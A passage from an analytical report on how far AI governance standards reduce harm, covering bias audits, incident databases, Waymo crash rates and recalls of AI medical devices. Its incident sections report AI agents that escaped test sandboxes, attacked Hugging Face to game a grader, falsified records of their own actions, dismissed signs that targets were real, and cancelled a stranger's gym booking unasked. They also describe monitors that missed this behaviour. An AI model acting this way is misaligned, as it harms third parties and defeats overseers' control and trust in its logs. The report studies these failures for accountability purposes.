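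The tracker marks several passages as template or shared wording. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since a template makes statements easier to compare, and other agencies may have copied from this one. The more important gap is that the agency gives no error rates or test results that would let readers check its claim that using AI to assess applications can make decisions more consistent and reduce human bias.

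### What a missing document means

If an Australian agency covered by the policy had no statement, a reader could reasonably conclude that it had broken the rule. In New York, a missing audit might mean that the employer broke the law, but Wright and colleagues list several lawful explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may have put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that have complied but can't tell how many have not.

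The compliance rate in New York therefore depends on how many employers had to post an audit, which nobody outside the companies knows. If all 14 employers that advertised jobs in the city and posted an audit were required to post one, the possible rates are as follows.

| Employers out of 267 that used a covered tool | Share of them that posted an audit |
|---|---|
| 267 | 5% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 28 | 50% |
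| 14 | 100% |

Surveys don't fill this gap. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 30% of product staff said they had tested for fairness or bias, six times the share of employers that had posted an audit. But the respondents worked in different jobs and countries, and they could count tests they never published. The difference could come from exaggeration, secrecy, or asking different people about different things.

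The city could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every large employer to declare in a public register whether it uses a covered tool and, if it says no, which part of the definition its tool fails to meet. Some employers would lie, but inspectors would have a specific claim to check, which a blank web page does not give them.

Even if every employer complied with Local Law 144, this would only produce audits, which are outputs rather than outcomes. An employer whose tool passes 50% of men and 25% of women obeys the law as long as it posts the ratio of 0.5 and notifies applicants, although other laws may still forbid the discrimination. The law is meant to lead applicants to avoid such employers, or to embarrass employers into buying fairer tools. But applicants would first have to find the audits, and trained students usually failed to find them in half an hour.

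One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York while continuing to use them elsewhere. This change in behaviour could have made hiring in the city either fairer or less fair, because the law doesn't require anyone to audit the human recruiters who took over.

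## What incident records and investigations show

Researchers can study outcomes by starting with cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, then working back to what the organisation had done beforehand. Public databases collect such cases, mostly from news reports. Companies and outside investigators have also published detailed accounts of a few serious incidents from 2026.

### What counts as an incident

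*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of an incident in databases and laws and finds that they differ on whether harm has to occur. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of AI failures, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. Under the EU AI Act, an incident is "serious" only if it leads to harm such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Under California's law on the most advanced models, a developer may have to report a model that deceived it to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody was hurt.

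Some counts of AI incidents also include precautions. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) covers OpenAI's decision to pause work on a model after tests suggested that the model might carry out cyberattacks by itself. The monitor would have had no such decision to record if OpenAI had not run the tests.

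Nobody has settled how to count repeated failures either. If a faulty update makes a chatbot give 10,000 people the wrong dose of a medicine, a database could record one incident or 10,000. Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for doing so in AI.

### Whether monitoring goes with compliance

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AIID to look for signs that organisations had taken the post-release steps set out in the EU AI Act, the AI RMF and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law). They began with 1,365 records and kept 1,123 after a first screening for relevance and date (2020 to 2026). They then removed malicious misuse and misinformation, which left 568, and two rounds of manual review reduced these to the 480 incidents that the results describe.

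Software searched the incident reports and their metadata for evidence on nine provisions and classed each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence. It counted words about recalls or shutdowns, for example, as evidence that an organisation had withdrawn its system.

| What the software looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release (EU AI Act, Article 72) | 77.1% of incidents non-compliant |
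| Formal reporting of serious incidents (Article 73) | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents it applied to |
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system | Evidence in 57.5% of incidents |
| Safeguards under the GDPR | Too little evidence to judge in 92.2% of 219 incidents |

Organisations found only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring, and journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders found the rest. The software classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as compliant or partially compliant with the EU AI Act, against 5.3% of the others. For the AI RMF, the figures were 95.8% and 58.1%. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that the ability to monitor is "a key condition" for effective governance after release.

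The design does not support that conclusion, mainly because the EU comparison is partly circular. Article 72 is about monitoring, and the software used the way an incident was detected as evidence on Article 72. Detection through a company's monitoring therefore counted in the incident's favour. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap ($p < 0.001$), but the coding rule may have helped to create it.

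The AI RMF comparison is less circular, but its result depends on who wrote the reports. When a company finds its own failure, it often writes the public account itself and will naturally mention its investigation and fixes. A journalist writing about someone the system harmed may not know about either. The keyword search could find more "compliance" in the company's account than in the journalist's, even if both companies had behaved identically.

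Mumtaz and colleagues also acknowledge that twenty-four incidents is a small group, that companies which monitor their systems may be better run in general, and that the AIID probably misses many failures that companies found and fixed quietly.

The word "non-compliant" can also be misleading. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so a company whose system failed in 2021 can't have broken it, and the Act's Article 72 covers only high-risk systems. The researchers treat MANAGE 4 of the AI RMF as being about withdrawing systems, but NIST uses it for monitoring, recovery and communication. Companies rarely publish the data protection assessments that the GDPR requires, which helps explain why the researchers found evidence of them in only 0.4% of incidents.

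A better study would record, before anything goes wrong, which companies monitor their systems, then count the harm per use at each. Even a sound version of the existing comparison would show only that monitoring is associated with other good paperwork, because it measures signs of compliance and not whether fewer people were hurt.

### How organisations respond

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues studied what happens after an AI incident. They took 9,705 entries from three incident collections, with one news article per entry, and used a language model to extract the reported responses. They could classify 6,893 of the entries.

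The researchers had to add four categories to MIT's taxonomy of mitigations: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Between 37% and 42% of the labels in each collection fell into these new categories. A catalogue of what experts propose therefore leaves out much of what organisations, courts and regulators reportedly do after something goes wrong.

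Denial is an especially useful category for safety. A company that denies a failure may protect its reputation, but it delays the information regulators need and leaves the hazard in place. Popchanovska and colleagues treat denial as a response that can prolong harm rather than a weak form of mitigation.

The taxonomy describes announcements more reliably than actions. If an article reports that a company "will retrain its model", the entry counts as a correction even if the company never does. The researchers did not check whether responses happened or worked.

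### Why counts are not rates

The number of reported incidents can rise while the rate falls. If reports double from 100 to 200 while use grows from 1 million to 4 million requests, the reported rate falls by half, from 100 to 50 per million requests.

Estimating the true rate also requires knowing the share of incidents that people report, $s$. With $N$ reports and exposure $E$, the true rate is $N/(sE)$. In this invented example, $s$ falls from 50% to 10%, perhaps because agents working unsupervised make mistakes that nobody notices.

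| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Requests | 1 million | 4 million |
| Reports per million requests | 100 | 50 |
| Share of incidents reported | 50% | 10% |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 2,000 |
| Actual incidents per million requests | 200 | 500 |

The reported rate halves, but the true rate rises two and a half times. Conversely, when a new law makes companies report more of their incidents, reports may rise even as systems become safer.

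Public databases have no good estimate of $s$ or $E$. AI companies seldom publish how much people use each product, whereas some operators of driverless cars report their mileage. Some evidence suggests that $s$ is low for serious failures inside AI companies. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR was able to do this because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it extensive non-public information. A database that relies on news articles would probably have missed many of these incidents.

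Automated monitoring doesn't catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

The metadata Mumtaz and colleagues describe cover the sector, technology, place and date, but not which standards the organisation followed. This is the most serious gap for judging whether standards work. Researchers would also need to know how much the systems were used. For example, if organisations that follow a standard account for 60 of 100 incidents but 80% of all use, they have more incidents than everyone else, but their rate per unit of use is less than 40% as high.

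### The attack on Hugging Face

Investigations of single incidents can show which protections an organisation had and where they failed. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet got around those limits and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

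About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete. They attacked largely to find out how the automatic grader worked, so that they could make it look as if they had succeeded. Some agents identified the attack as wrong and refused to take part, but most of those that found the messages during the attack joined in.

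The protections failed in different ways:

- **Some were absent.** OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, and other safeguards on the products it sells, but it did not apply them to these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
- **Some were present but ineffective.** OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws to get out. An internal team also noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not learn how significant these were. They repaired the affected service, and the tests resumed.
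- **Some problems were apparently unforeseen.** OpenAI had not planned for agents on separate tasks to organise themselves. It had also given them no good way to stop. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group.

The monitoring estimate deserves some caution. OpenAI improved its monitors after learning about this particular behaviour, so they should be good at finding it. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff failed to act on the signs in May. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

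For the independent investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They did not cover OpenAI's response or planned fixes, or check the claims in the company's report. The public therefore has independent evidence about what the agents did, but mostly OpenAI's own account of which safeguards were missing and what they would have achieved.

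In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, independent investigators found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The changes were small, but they matter for any standard that relies on records, because an auditor who assumes that an agent's log is accurate could miss them.

Much of the published guidance on agents would have applied here, such as Microsoft's advice to log their actions and be able to halt them. OpenAI already had similar protections for its customers, so its main failure was not applying them more widely. A company could likewise follow a good standard for its products but not for the research systems where its most capable models run first.

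### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests.

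The missing practices were fairly ordinary. Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The instructions also did not limit where the models could look for the hidden information they had to find. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

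Mumtaz and colleagues' software would probably have classified these incidents as internally detected, and therefore as likely evidence of good monitoring. But Anthropic looked for them only after another company's models had caused a public incident.

The first review also missed a set of runs with internet access. In a follow-up, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, and described a much larger search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others of similar severity. The incident rate depends heavily on the denominator. Six affected runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while all seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. Neither figure measures the risk to an ordinary user, because all seven runs were tests in which the model had been told to break into something. The most useful rate would be based on the number of such tests that were mistakenly online.

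Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had played down evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. An investigator who stopped at the first explanation would have recommended better network checks and probably no change to training.

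Anthropic's usual pre-release checks had not revealed behaviour this severe. The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The lower rate may not be progress, because the newer models acted only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true this time.

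The follow-up describes a failure shared between safeguards. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led that monitor to conclude that the setting was simulated.

### The Medicare portal

In the third case, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching healthcare costs reached non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). The prime minister said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both sides said there was no evidence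 that the agent had reached patients' records.

The delay is better documented than the access itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a summary of press reports and official statements, OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. Staff at the responsible agency read the email the next day, informed the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

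OpenAI took about two months to detect the access and almost another month to report it, and the agency took 11 more days to ask for details. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A rule limited to serious harm might not have required it to do so. Under the EU's definition, for example, access to aggregate statistics would probably not count as a serious incident.

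There is less evidence for this case than for the other two, and part of the security weakness was in the portal itself. The evidence supports the conclusion that monitoring and notification were too slow, but it does not yet show which change to the agent's design would have prevented the access.

### What the cases can and can't show

| | Absent | Present but ineffective | Apparently not foreseen |
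|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Product safeguards and monitors on the tests | Isolated environment; handling of early warnings | Organised cooperation between isolated agents |
| Anthropic's tests | Checks of internet access; live monitoring; limits on targets | Checks of the models before release | Models explaining away signs that targets were real |
| Medicare portal | Timely detection | Notification of the government | Unclear from the public evidence |

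Lu and Bengio, whose assurance architecture responds to these incidents, sorted the failures in the first two cases and two others into ten types. Two types are mainly failures of the model, such as deception. Five are mainly failures of the surrounding system, such as weak checks on who may do what, and three involve both. In one of the other cases, which came from ordinary use, a man asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled another person's place without being told to. The agent could not restore the booking when he asked.

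The table supports the argument for several layers of protection, because in each case more than one thing went wrong. But Lu and Bengio chose the cases and assigned the failures afterwards, when it was easy to see which protection would have helped. They had no comparable list of cases in which a protection worked and nothing happened.

A single case can disprove a general claim. The Hugging Face incident, for example, disproved the claim that testing an isolated environment guarantees that it will hold. A case can also show how a failure happens, such as when a warning never reaches the people who could act on it. But one case can't show how common the failure is, or how much a missing practice would have reduced the risk.

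Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests a year, 950 of them without live monitoring, and two go badly wrong. Even if monitoring made no difference, there would be about a 90% chance that both failures came from unmonitored tests. An investigator who finds that neither test was monitored therefore can't conclude from that alone that the lack of monitoring contributed to the failures. It may have, but showing this would take evidence of how monitoring would have changed the outcome, for example from replaying the incidents with a monitor in place.

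### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Incident records are biased towards failure, since a test that prevents an incident usually leaves nothing to report. The clearest recent exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. The company shelved it in late September because it fell short in internal alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that researchers had raised the concerns during testing. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

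Test results had also slowed an earlier model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyberattack abilities in the upcoming model, so it expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI later described a "blocking" alignment evaluation that takes place before staff can use such models.

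The cancelled release is fairly good evidence that testing can change a decision, because OpenAI gave up a product and a planned release date at some commercial cost. It also shows that a company can let a failed safety test block a release, which the AWS lens does not require.

The decision is much weaker evidence about standards. OpenAI may have had these tests because of a published framework, its own researchers' concerns or the Hugging Face incident two months earlier, and the decision alone doesn't show which. The amount of harm avoided is also unknown. The model might have caused serious incidents, or customers' safeguards might have contained it. The tests could also have raised a false alarm, in which case customers lost a useful model with no gain in safety.

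## Outcome data from driverless cars and medical devices

Most incident databases lack the exposure data needed to calculate a rate. Driverless cars and medical devices are partial exceptions. Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and one of them, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised and keeps a public record of recalls. Researchers can therefore calculate Waymo's crash rate per mile and the share of authorised devices that have been recalled.

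### Safety cases and UL 4600

Engineers who build driverless cars often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The main standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which added trucks.

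A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones that engineers can test. UL Standards & Engagement, for example, divides the claim that a car avoids pedestrians into the claims that it manoeuvres around pedestrians it detects and that it stops if it can't. A company would then need evidence that the car detects people in the dark and brakes soon enough at each speed. An assessor would look for gaps. For example, no sensor can detect a child behind a parked van, so the company might need a further claim that the car slows down near schools.

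Phil Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, told Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're not standardizing the product. We're standardizing the safety case." UL 4600 falls between a management system standard and a product requirement. A company has to argue that a specific vehicle is safe, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require, but it can choose its own design and tests. The standard lists hazards to consider so that companies don't forget one. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes its requirements, in its scope, as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

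A persuasive argument can still be wrong, and crash data provide a check on it.

### Waymo's crash rate

The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Waymo's own researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. They counted crashes in the 127 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to September 2025. They took the crashes from the reports to NHTSA and included those that were another driver's fault.

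The human benchmark used 2023 crash and mileage records from the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Scanlon and colleagues added hourly traffic data to compare Waymo with people driving in the same places, on the same days of the week and at the same times of day.

| Crash outcome | Waymo's rate compared with the human benchmark | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% |
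| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% |

People crash two to six times as often per mile between midnight and 4 a.m. as they do on average. The share of miles driven overnight is about four times as large for Waymo as for people, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). Scanlon and colleagues estimated that people who drove where and when Waymo does would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population. This adjustment makes Waymo look better, but without it, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still be roughly 69% to 75% lower than people's.

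Waymo estimated that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Given the 82% reduction, that implies about 80 crashes for Waymo and about 440 for human drivers.

### Criticism and an independent check

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026), the journalist David Zipper disputed the claim that robotaxis are safer and added that, even if they are, there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes. A reply in the magazine The Argument, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, defended Waymo's figures but quoted a supporter who conceded that they would be "more credible" from someone else. The supporter pointed out that outsiders could do the analysis with public data, but that nobody had.

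Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did so in July. Their paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers an earlier period, from July 2021 to December 2024. Their main difficulty was that companies had to report even tiny scrapes to NHTSA, while people don't tell the police about more than half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted the "maybe" cases as reportable, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

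Of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars, 159 met this criterion, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The reduction varied between cities, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, though that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, but the mix of cities makes almost no difference to the overall result. If people had driven Waymo's mileage in each city at the local human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

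A stronger objection is that Waymo's cars often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt. Of the 64 cars, 31 were empty when they crashed. Of the 33 crashes with passengers on board, 15 involved an injury or possible injury, compared with 6 of the 31 without. If the empty cars had been involved in injuries as often as the occupied ones, the total would rise from 21 to about 29, and Waymo's rate would be about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues note, unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic.

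Some kinds of crash are too few to support a useful comparison with human drivers. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human rate, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate.

The IIHS data cover too few miles to show whether Waymo reduces deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the data, while human drivers in the same areas had one per 45 million miles. A fleet with the human rate would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 136 million miles without one to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Koopman estimated in an older post, *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, that this might take 20 years at the company's mileage then. Waymo has grown much faster since and had passed 220 million miles by July 2026, but it still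 called fatal crashes too rare for a direct comparison. The 90% reduction in the "serious or fatal" category therefore doesn't establish a 90% reduction in deaths.

Another criticism is that the average may hide conditions in which the cars do badly. Gizmodo reported on a matched comparison in which automated cars had fewer accidents overall but 5.25 times as many at dawn and dusk, and about twice as many when turning. Scanlon and colleagues found that Waymo had lower rates of injury and airbag crashes in every time window they examined, but the published windows last four hours and could hide a bad half-hour at dusk. Other evidence on turning is more favorable to Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of 56.7 million miles in which the company's largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

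### The companies without a rate

No national rule requires companies to publish mileage, so both teams relied on figures that Waymo chose to release. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless-mode crashes that passed the IIHS test. Teoh and colleagues couldn't tell whether that was a good or bad record because they had no comparable mileage for Cruise. Companies with poor records have less reason to publish, like the New York employers whose bias audits came out badly. Although Waymo's rate is good evidence about Waymo, it therefore provides very little evidence about driverless cars in general.

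*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. The comparison can therefore include every company that files reports, but it would not detect a doubling in a company's crashes of every type, because the mix would stay the same.

Mandatory reporting also has weaknesses. NHTSA reached a settlement with Cruise after the company failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. In June 2025 the agency raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash, so a fall in reports after that date may not mean the cars improved.

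### Why UL 4600 can't take the credit

Neither Scanlon's published summary nor the IIHS paper covers whether Waymo followed UL 4600 or what the company changed as a result. Even if Waymo followed every clause, the low crash rate could have other causes. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive driving, which software would avoid with or without a standard. Waymo also kept its driverless cars off freeways during the IIHS study and expanded one city at a time.

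In 2017, three years before the first edition of UL 4600, Teoh and Kidd found that the cars of Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, had a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers. Test drivers could take over those cars, so the comparison with today's 68% is rough. Still, a large advantage over human drivers was clearly possible before UL 4600.

The standard may have helped in ways that crash rates can't isolate, for example by making engineers look for a hazard they had missed. To estimate that effect, researchers would need to compare similar companies that did and didn't use the standard, but so far only one company publishes enough mileage to be compared.

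### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices offer more variety, because the same regulator has reviewed products from hundreds of manufacturers, with different amounts of testing. Nearly all AI-enabled devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer doesn't have to test the device prospectively on patients.

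Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched FDA records from November 2024 for recalls of 950 AI-enabled devices. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), many of them more than once, in 182 recall events. Of these, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement.

Of the 182 events, 43% came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This figure is an imperfect measure of how early recalls come, because one device can account for several events and a device cleared in 2024 hadn't been on the market long enough to have a late recall. Their survival estimates account for both problems by counting only each device's first recall and adjusting for its time on the market. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first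 year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two after that. Recalls were therefore most frequent in the first year, but a large majority of devices went five years without one.

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no clinical validation in their FDA summaries had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty. Because recalls are rare, these devices were also about 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from private ones (2.4 to 14.6).

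A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

### Other explanations for the recalls

Lack of testing may well lead to recalls, since a company that never tries its device on real patients' data is less likely to find faults before customers do. But Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for whether a device was only software or included hardware, which can overheat, break or lose its connection.

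A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 12% of devices with hardware and 2% of software-only devices are recalled, whether or not they were tested. If 60% of untested devices but only 15% of tested ones contain hardware, the recall rate will be 8% for untested devices and 3.5% for tested ones. Untested devices would be more than twice as likely to be recalled, even though testing made no difference.

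The 12% and 2% are close to the real figures in a follow-up, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026). It covers 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 by the end of August 2024.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No such study | 218 | 7.8% |
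| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Before adjustment, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one. Adjusting for device type and many other features removed most of this difference. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. The association with hardware was much clearer: devices with hardware had 4.45 times the recall rate of those without it (1.92 to 10.66).

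Ren and colleagues still conclude that missing clinical evidence is associated with a higher risk of recall, because they had decided to accept any association with at least an 80% probability, a much lower threshold than the usual 95%.

Their model may also understate the effect of testing. It adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release, such as wrong results. If poor testing leads to wrong results, which then lead to a recall, this adjustment removes part of the effect of testing. The model is also designed to pull weak estimates towards zero, which is sensible with only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 candidate factors. The true effect is probably between the two studies' estimates. The second study isn't an independent replication, since both teams started from the same FDA list.

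Company size could explain much of the difference between public and private manufacturers. Public companies made 53% of the devices in the first study but 99% of the recalled units, which suggests that their products are much more widely used. A fault that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably be found in a device used by a million patients, but may never be found in one used by 500. Large companies may also have more staff to investigate complaints. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push public companies to launch too early, but they have no data on that.

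A recall is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a manufacturer may recall a device after it hurt people or after finding a fault before it hurt anyone. A device that nobody monitors may never be recalled. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, although an update is the natural way to fix an AI model. A device can also work as designed without helping anyone. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, from August 2026, found that the overwhelming majority of cleared devices had no linked prospective evaluation of outcomes that matter to patients.

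The two studies are useful but not decisive for a regulator deciding whether to require clinical testing. They are weaker evidence about standards, because neither team recorded which standards the manufacturers followed.

### What other uses of AI lack

Even these two fields fall short in places, but most other uses of AI have much less to work with.

| | Waymo's cars | AI-enabled medical devices | A general-purpose chatbot or agent |
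|---|---|---|---|
| Defined task | Driving on permitted roads | The medical use the FDA authorised | Almost anything a user asks for |
| Mandatory reporting | Crashes | Adverse events, by manufacturers | Some serious incidents, under a few laws |
| Agreed harm | Injuries and deaths | Injuries and wrong diagnoses, though these studies counted recalls | Disputed, and often hard to observe |
| Exposure | Miles, which Waymo publishes voluntarily | Number of devices, but not of patients | Seldom public |
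| Human baseline | Crashes per mile in the same cities | None in the recall studies | Different for every task |

A defined task makes the other features possible. Because a taxi's task is clear, people can agree on what counts as a failure and how often human drivers fail. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot may not know how many conversations belong to each use, in which case it couldn't calculate a separate failure rate for each.

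Outcome data for narrower AI systems could come much closer to the data for driverless cars. For example, a regulator could require every hospital that sorts patients' messages with AI to report how many urgent messages it received and how many the system misfiled. Researchers could then calculate an error rate. Each hospital would also have to measure how often nurses misfile urgent messages before it switched the system on, so that researchers could compare the two rates.

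## Comparing organisations that adopt a standard with those that do not

Even if every hospital reported an accurate error rate, researchers would have to work out how much of any improvement came from a standard. They could compare organisations that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not, and see whose results improved more. Researchers have done this for several older standards, with mixed findings.

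### A proposal for evaluating AI standards

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) proposes applying this kind of comparison to AI. The report, which NIST published in January as a basis for discussion, does not evaluate any actual standard. Lane found "very little previous work" on whether standards in general achieve their goals, and described the literature on emerging technologies such as AI as "even more scarce or nonexistent". She blames poor data and a tendency to treat publishing a standard as the goal.

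Her method starts with a chain of five stages. The last column below adapts one of her examples, software that matches records from different government databases.

| Stage | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts' time, existing research, advice from people the standard will affect | Statisticians and benefits staff join a committee |
| Activities | The work of developing the standard | The committee drafts a way to measure matching errors |
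| Outputs | The published standard | A document on testing record-matching software |
| Outcomes | Mainly adoption, and a market in testing and certification | Agencies test their software as the document describes |
| Goals | Faster innovation, lower costs, trustworthy AI | Fewer people lose benefits because the software confused them with someone else |

A standards body controls only the first three stages. Lane's "outcomes" are also mostly about adoption, so effects on people come under her "goals".

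Lane defines a standard's impact as the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened otherwise. This counterfactual could involve no standard or a different one. Her examples don't always follow this definition. For a terminology standard, she suggests that the counterfactual might be the same sector before adoption, although she warns elsewhere that a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading.

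She also describes what can make an evaluation invalid:

- **Internal validity.** Something other than the standard may have caused the change. Many AI products draw on several standards, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one.
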